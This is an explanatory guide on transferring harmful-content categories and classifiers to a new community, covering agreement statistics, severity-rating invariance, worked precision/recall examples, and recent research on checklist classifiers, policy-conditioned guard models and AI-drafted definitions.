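The posts used to test transfer have to come from the new group. When disabled Indians rated comments collected for an American study, their explanations gave only hints of what was missing.

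### The boundary of a category

Next, both groups label the same posts for one category without seeing each other's answers. The posts should come from both places and include plenty of harmless ones that resemble harmful ones. Here is an invented result for 200 posts, where each group's label is its majority answer:

| | New group includes it | New group leaves it out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
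| Source group includes it | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Source group leaves it out | 5 | 135 | 140 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The groups agree on the 15 posts that both include and the 135 that both leave out:

observed agreement = (15 + 135) / 200 = 0.75

The source group includes 30% of the posts and the new group 10%, so by chance they would agree on

expected agreement = (0.30 × 0.10) + (0.70 × 0.90) = 0.66

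Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, is then

κ = (0.75 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66) = 0.09 / 0.34 ≈ 0.26

Agreement on three-quarters of the posts overstates how well the category transferred, because most of it comes from posts that both groups left out of the category. The new group accepted only 15 of the 60 posts that the source group included. The source group alone included 45 of the 50 disputed posts, so the new group's category is mainly narrower. An even split would have suggested that the two groups had different things in mind.

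Whether 0.26 is low depends on how well annotators agree within each group. The team can split each group's annotators into random halves and calculate kappa between the halves. If the new group's halves reach only 0.30, the move to a new population explains little of the disagreement. If both groups' halves reach 0.70, the groups draw the boundary in different places, and the team should read the 50 disputed posts with people from both groups.

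### Severity

Two groups can agree on what belongs in a category and still disagree about how bad it is. Comparing their average ratings is risky, because a 6 out of 10 may not mean the same thing to both. The scale should work the same way in each group, which psychologists call measurement invariance. Ratings of the same posts should rise and fall together in each group, a one-point difference should reflect the same difference in severity, and people who find a post equally bad should give it the same number.

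Differential item functioning is a failure of this requirement on a particular item. The idea comes from exams, where a question has the problem if equally able students from two groups have different chances of getting it right. In a test of harm ratings, a post takes the place of the exam question, and a rater's general strictness takes the place of ability. These average ratings are invented:

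| Post | Source group | New group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A threat | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| A slur | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| An accusation of faking a disability | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| "Look at you, making toast!" | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The new group rates the first three posts one point lower. Its members may be less bothered by abuse, or they may avoid the top of the scale, and we can't tell which from the ratings alone. Either way, a moderator could handle those posts in the same order in both places. The toast comment is rated three points lower than it would be if the same one-point gap applied, so it needs another explanation. The new group may not think the comment belongs in the scheme at all.

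With enough raters, analysts can test each post formally. If the question is whether a post is bad enough to hide, and p is the probability that a rater says yes, a common model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bθ + cG + dθG

θ is the rater's strictness, estimated from their answers to other posts, and G is 0 for the source group and 1 for the new group. If c is far from zero, raters of average strictness (θ = 0) answer differently depending on their group. If d is far from zero, the size of that difference changes with strictness. If both are near zero, equally strict raters answer similarly in both groups.

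The estimate of strictness will be wrong if half the posts behind it also mean different things to the two groups, so analysts try to base it on posts they have reason to believe both groups read the same way. The method also tends to need a couple of hundred raters in each group, far more than most community projects have. A small team can instead make a table like the one above and ask people to explain the largest gaps.

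### What happens to the classifier

Suppose that a classifier trained on the source group's labels flags 90% of the posts that group included and 5% of those it left out. Suppose also that its errors depend only on the source group's labels, so that it is no better at finding posts that the new group would include too. In the worked example, it would flag these numbers of posts on average:

| Posts | Number | Share flagged | Number flagged |
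|---|---|---|---|
| Included by both groups | 15 | 90% | 13.5 |
| Included only by the source group | 45 | 90% | 40.5 |
| Included only by the new group | 5 | 5% | 0.25 |
| Left out by both | 135 | 5% | 6.75 |
| Total | 200 | | 61 |

By the source group's labels, 54 of the 61 flags are correct:

precision = 54 / 61 ≈ 89%; recall = 54 / 60 = 90%

By the new group's labels, only 13.5 + 0.25 = 13.75 are:

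precision = 13.75 / 61 ≈ 23%; recall = 13.75 / 20 ≈ 69%

The model hasn't changed, but more than three-quarters of the posts it flags are now ones the new group wouldn't flag. More training on the same labels would hardly help, because even a classifier that copied the source group perfectly would have a precision of 25% (15/60) and a recall of 75% (15/20) by the new group's labels.

The assumption about errors is a little pessimistic, because posts that both groups include are probably clearer and easier to detect. Even if the classifier caught all 15 and still flagged 61 posts, though, its precision would rise only to 25%. The small number of posts is a bigger problem. The 95% confidence interval for 15 out of 20 runs from about 53% to 89%, so the team should label more posts before it relies on the recall figure.

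The team also needs to know what a good score would be. It can compare each new group member's labels with the majority label of the other members, then calculate precision and recall as it did for the classifier. If members typically reach a precision of 70%, the classifier's 23% is very poor. If they reach 30%, the category is the main problem, and no classifier will do well on it.

### Five repairs

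| Repair | Main cost | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Start again with the new group | Another full round of recruiting, coding and annotation | People outside the coding team still choose "none of these" |
| Build a derived etic scheme | A local coding project in each group, then a comparison | The shared part contains little except slurs and threats |
| Split the category into questions | Writing and testing each question, and often more computation per post | Wrong answers to one question cause most of the errors |
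| Keep separate labels for each group | Annotators in every group, and a rule for whose label applies | Nobody can say which label fits a post sent from one group to another |
| Write the local definition into a policy-conditioned classifier | Little writing, but a locally labelled test set | The verdicts stay the same when the definition changes |

Starting again makes most sense when coverage is poor. The new coders should not see the borrowed scheme until they have their own categories, or they are likely to sort their material under its headings.

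Separate labels suit groups that understand each other's position but still disagree. In the worked example, each post would carry two labels, and a model could learn to predict both. But the new group's label applies to only a tenth of the posts, so collecting 300 positive examples would take about 3,000 labelled posts. The platform also has to choose which group's label to use when an American compliments an Indian. The recipient's group is the natural choice, since the harm would fall on the recipient. It would be better to let users specify their group in a setting than to guess it from their profiles.

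### Building a derived etic scheme

A derived etic scheme keeps what separate local schemes have in common, but Berry's sequence does not specify how to decide whether two categories match. One practical method is to have the groups exchange examples.

Each group first codes its own material and writes its own definitions. It then gives the other group 20 typical posts from each category, with the category names removed, and the other group sorts them into its own scheme. Suppose the invented coders, who have categories for disbelief and patronising praise, do this with a group in another country:

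| Category and its owner | Where the other group puts the 20 posts | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Disbelief (source group) | 17 in "asked for proof", 3 nowhere | Shared |
| Asked for proof (new group) | 16 in "disbelief", 4 nowhere | Shared |
| Patronising praise (source group) | 6 in "pity", 14 nowhere | Local to the source group |
| Exposing a disability in public (new group) | 2 in "disbelief", 18 nowhere | Local to the new group |

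The exchange has to run in both directions. If the new group had put all the source group's disbelief posts into a much broader category of "rudeness", the match would have looked perfect in that direction only. The two groups then write a joint definition of the shared category and test it on new posts with people who took no part in the exchange. The seven unplaced posts help them find the category's limits.

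A derived etic scheme allows comparison only on the categories that groups share. A platform could report how often disabled people in both countries receive demands for proof, but not which country has more patronising praise. The main danger is that managers will keep the shared categories and drop the local ones to save money. Groups agree most easily about open hostility, so the platform could pay for two coding projects and end up with much the same list that experts would have written.

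### Splitting a category into questions

Groups that disagree about a label may still agree on the facts behind it. For patronising praise, annotators could answer these questions:

1. Is the recipient disabled?
2. Does the comment express praise or admiration?
3. Is it about an everyday activity, or about simply being disabled?
4. Did the recipient present the activity as an achievement?

The source group's rule requires a yes to the first three questions and a no to the fourth. A group that accepts compliments from friends could use the same answers and add a question about how well the two people know each other. The team would then change the rule instead of relabelling everything.

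In *xList-Hate*, Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to hate speech. They wrote ten yes-or-no questions based on legal definitions and platform policies, such as whether a text contains a slur, threatens harm or only quotes someone else. A language model answers each question separately and is never asked to decide whether the text is hate speech. A decision tree, a short chain of yes-or-no branches, then turns the answers into a label. The tree learns from an existing dataset which answers matter for that dataset.

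The measure of performance was AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen hateful post a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. In 37 of 40 comparisons, the checklist did better than asking the same model directly whether a post was hateful, though the checklist's decision tree had the advantage of training on other hate speech data.

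The evidence on transfer is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Girón and colleagues emphasise relative AUC, which divides a classifier's score on a new dataset by its score on the dataset it was trained on. A classifier can therefore have a high relative AUC because it scored poorly on its training dataset. With the smallest model and one training dataset, the checklist's relative score was 108%, compared with 99% for ordinary fine-tuning, but its average AUC on the other datasets was 0.68, compared with 0.85 for fine-tuning. The checklist had the higher average AUC on other datasets in eight of the 24 pairings of a model with a training dataset.

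Its best result came from a 24-billion-parameter model with training data from HateXplain. The checklist averaged 0.90 on other datasets, compared with 0.66 for the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning seems riskier than the checklist when the training data are narrow, but not worse in general.

The ten questions would be a poor fit for compliments. The trees relied mostly on the questions about dehumanisation, threats, slurs, the speaker's endorsement and incitement. The question about whether members of the target group would reasonably feel harmed had little effect on the result, probably because in these datasets its answer added little to the others. But it might be the only useful question for a compliment like "You did your own shopping? Amazing!"

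Fixed questions can also override insiders' judgment. In one example, the model treated a common in-group spelling of the n-word as a slur, and the checklist classified the post as hateful, although the dataset had not labeled it that way. Girón and colleagues call the dataset's label an apparent error, but it may well have been right, given how Black annotators in other studies read such posts.

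In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) found less benefit from splitting. They used fixed rules instead of a learned tree, and compared ten models' direct answers with answers assembled from two or three questions. On three datasets, splitting clearly improved 6 of 30 results and worsened 11. It mostly helped models that had flagged many harmless posts. One small model had labeled almost every comment in one dataset as hateful, and splitting corrected 1,255 of those false positives, usually because the model detected abuse but no attack on identity.

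When a judgment is split into several questions, one weak question can make the overall verdict much worse. One model's recall on a set of test cases dropped from 0.76 to 0.17 after such a split. Even small error rates compound when every answer must be right. If a model answers each of four questions correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all four right only 0.95⁴, or 81%, of the time. The team should therefore have people label the individual answers, at least on a sample, to find the weak question.

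### How a policy-conditioned classifier works

Rewriting the policy text that a policy-conditioned classifier reads is the easiest repair to try. *SingGuard* (2026), from Ant Group's AI Security Lab, describes one such model for text and images. The operator supplies a list of rules, and the model returns "safe" or "unsafe" and names the rule that the content breaks. Content that no rule covers can pass as safe. In its slow mode, the model summarises the content and marks each rule as hit, not hit or not applicable before giving a verdict. A hybrid mode answers immediately and goes through the rules only when confidence is low.

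The developers trained the model on the same content under different rules. They narrowed a rule, widened it or added an exemption, and then relabelled the content, so that the model couldn't succeed by memorising which content was bad. On a test with changing rules, the model's slow mode still got about one verdict in four wrong, but its accuracy of 0.74 was higher than the 0.65 of Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model.

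A model can receive a policy without making much use of it. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took content that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the policy, which made "safe" the correct answer. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, changed its verdict to safe in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model built to follow supplied policies, changed its verdict in only 36%. In the other cases, it still called the content unsafe, although no remaining rule banned it. Changing the order of the rules also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy by 7.4 percentage points.

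Li and colleagues conclude that specialised training weakened the ability to reason about policies, but their comparison doesn't establish this because they didn't test the model DynaGuard was made from. Still, there is a clear practical risk that a platform could delete "patronising praise" from its Indian policy and the classifier would still flag compliments.

Adding a definition can be just as unpredictable. Paschalides and colleagues tested seven classifiers on four English datasets, with and without each dataset's definition. With the definition, agreement with the dataset's labels clearly rose in 8 of the 28 comparisons, clearly fell in 8 and showed no clear change in 12. In one case, the definition corrected 7% of a model's answers but turned another 14% from right to wrong. CoPE, a model trained to apply written policies, agreed less with the labels on three of the four datasets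 when it had the definition.

Flaws in the datasets may explain some of those losses. Annotators don't always follow their own guidelines, so a model that applies the definition faithfully can disagree with the labels. For one dataset, the researchers had to use a definition from an earlier study. The comparison left out the two strongest models in the paper, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, which might use a definition better. Paschalides and colleagues recommend testing any model on a sample labelled under the platform's own policy, and these results don't show that a platform can skip that test.

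### Image models and changing policies

The clearest experiments come from image moderation, where researchers can change the policy while keeping the picture the same. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) wrote five policies, ranging from one that allowed every picture in the test to one that banned even a kiss. They trained copies of a general model, each on one policy, and tested every copy on all five. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce given answers, while reinforcement learning has it produce its own answers and rewards the correct ones.

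| Training | Policy 1 (all allowed) | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 (strictest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 21 | 37 | 71 | 70 |
| Fine-tuning on policy 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning on policy 1 | 50 | 21 | 35 | 71 | 66 |
| Fine-tuning on policy 5 | 41 | 19 | 41 | 73 | 84 |
| Reinforcement learning on policy 5 | 42 | 18 | 38 | 72 | 73 |

(Scores are accuracy for policy 1 and F1 for the others, as percentages.)

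The collapse after fine-tuning on policy 1 is unsurprising, because every picture was safe under that policy and the model could get a perfect score by always answering "safe". Reinforcement learning avoided the collapse, partly because it changed the model so little. Training on policy 1 this way raised the model's score on that policy by only three points.

In a fairer comparison, Piao and colleagues used the same larger training set for both methods. The fine-tuned model averaged 32.8 across the five policies and the reinforcement-learning model 45.6, both below the original model's 48.7 without any safety training. Reinforcement learning slightly exceeded the original model, at 49.4, only after the researchers added pairs of nearly identical pictures, one with the harmful detail edited out.

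Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a stricter measure in *PolicyShiftGuard*. They showed a model the same picture under two policies, one that allowed it and one that banned it, and gave credit only if both answers were right. For instance, their social media policy allows a photo of a recognisable face, but their street-view policy bans it. Piao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning model scored 4.0 out of 100, and Gemini 3 Flash, the best commercial model tested, scored 50.6.

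Song and colleagues' own model scored 72.1 after training on such matched pairs. Removing the part of the training that directly compared the two policies lowered its average F1 from 76.9 to 59.2. A version that used written reasoning and reinforcement learning reached 64.6. Matched examples seem to have mattered more than using reinforcement learning.

A team with a text classifier can use this measure too. The 50 posts on which the two groups disagreed in the worked example can serve as the pairs. The team gives the classifier each post twice, once with each group's definition, and counts the post as correct only if each verdict matches that of the group whose definition was used. A classifier that ignores the definition will give the same verdict both times, so it will be right exactly half the time but score zero on this measure.

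### Can a written definition carry what insiders know?

Song and colleagues derived their labels from explicit rules about visible features, such as "block if the picture shows a licence plate". Doing well on that test shows that a model can follow explicit rules, but much of what insiders know has never been stated as rules.

Some of what community experts know can be written down once someone asks them the right question. After the Chicago experts explained that a clapping-hands emoji could mean a shooting, anyone could add that to a glossary for annotators or a model.

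Other knowledge shows up mainly in people's judgements. A disabled person may hear condescension in a compliment without being able to say which words made it condescending. Examples can convey some of this knowledge, though they didn't teach the small models in the autism research to recognise descriptions of autism as a deficit. On randomly drawn YouTube comments, gpt-5.4 with written definitions performed worse than a small classifier trained on local labels. The labels apparently contained something the definitions left out, though some of it may have been the annotators' habits.

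No definition can supply facts about particular people, such as who in a neighbourhood died last week. The classifier would need that context along with the post, or a local person would have to review the post.

A team can find where its definition falls short by having both careful outsiders and the classifier apply it, then comparing their labels with the new group's. If the outsiders match the group and the classifier doesn't, the definition is probably adequate and the model is misapplying it. If neither matches, the group should look at the errors and explain what they missed. The team adds these explanations to the definition each round and can stop when new ones no longer improve the match on fresh posts.

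### Drafting definitions with AI

Writing definitions for several groups is slow, and a language model can produce a draft in minutes. Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested this on two concepts, including hate-based rhetoric, in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*. They use "systematization" to mean turning a broad concept into an explicit account that people can measure. Their format breaks a concept into patterns with slots, such as text that refers to a [target group] and conveys a [hate expression] towards it. Each slot has a list of possible values, each with a definition.

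The researchers compared two ways of using OpenAI's o3 model to write the specification. In the direct method, it wrote the whole thing from one prompt. In the other, one copy of the model reviewed the literature, others played a panel of experts who proposed examples over several rounds, and two more drafted and criticised the specification. They also converted an existing academic definition into the same format by hand.

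An expert who had helped write the paper spent about 15 hours judging the three specifications of hate-based rhetoric. All three scored 1 out of 5 for clarity. For fine distinctions, the two AI drafts scored 3 and the converted definition, which its original authors hadn't written for this format, scored 1. The AI drafts' main fault was inconsistency. One defined target groups by a list of characteristics, but the slot's values omitted some of them and added migration status. Another entry defined race and ethnicity as references to groups by race and ethnicity. The copy of the model that criticised the drafts did not prevent these faults.

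Agarwal and colleagues say that simulated experts are no substitute for real ones or for affected communities. A drafter that starts from published literature will tend to reproduce published categories. Agarwal and colleagues' abridged example of a hate specification lists slurs, negative stereotypes and dehumanisation, none of which describes a compliment. They didn't test whether the drafts improved annotations.

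A team could reverse the order of work by starting with the community's codes, memos and borderline cases and using the model only to arrange them in a consistent format. Community members would then check every definition against the posts that led to it.

The paper's method for comparing specifications may turn out to be more useful than the drafts. Annotators, or a model, label the same texts under two schemes, and a simple statistical model tries to predict each label in one scheme from the labels in the other:

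recoverability = 1 − (uncertainty that remains) / (uncertainty at the start)

A score of 1 means that one scheme's labels determine the other's, and a score of 0 means that they give no information about the other's. In the worked example, the source group's labels would remove about 15% of the uncertainty about the new group's labels, and the new group's labels would remove about 8% of the uncertainty about the source group's. A team building a derived etic scheme could use these scores to find possible matches between two long lists of categories, and then have the groups exchange examples for those matches.

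### Deciding what to do with a borrowed scheme

A team should work down this table from the top, because the later results are hard to interpret until the earlier tests are done.

| What the team finds | Likely problem | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| It has no members of the new group and no local labels | Unknown | Use the classifier only to suggest posts for human review, and recruit people before automating anything |
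| Members of the new group agree with each other no better than with the source group | An unclear category, or real disagreement within the group | Clarify the definition with members, or let individual users choose what to filter |
| Most of the posts members bring fit no category | The wrong scheme | Start again with local coding |
| Some posts fit no category, and they resemble one another | An absent category | Code those posts and add a local category |
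| Each group is consistent, but they include different posts | A shifted boundary | Read the disputed posts, then split the category into questions or write a local definition |
| The groups include the same posts but rate them all higher or lower | A difference in severity or in how people use the scale | Keep the definitions and ask members whether the penalties are right |
| A few posts have very different ratings | A boundary or an absent category that the earlier tests missed | Ask for explanations before changing any penalty |
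| The groups agree, but the classifier matches neither | The model or its training data | Keep the scheme and collect local labels |
| The classifier's verdicts don't change with the definition | A model that isn't using the policy | Try another model, or train on matched pairs |
| Several groups need their own categories and a common report | No single scheme will do both jobs | Build a derived etic scheme and keep its local categories |
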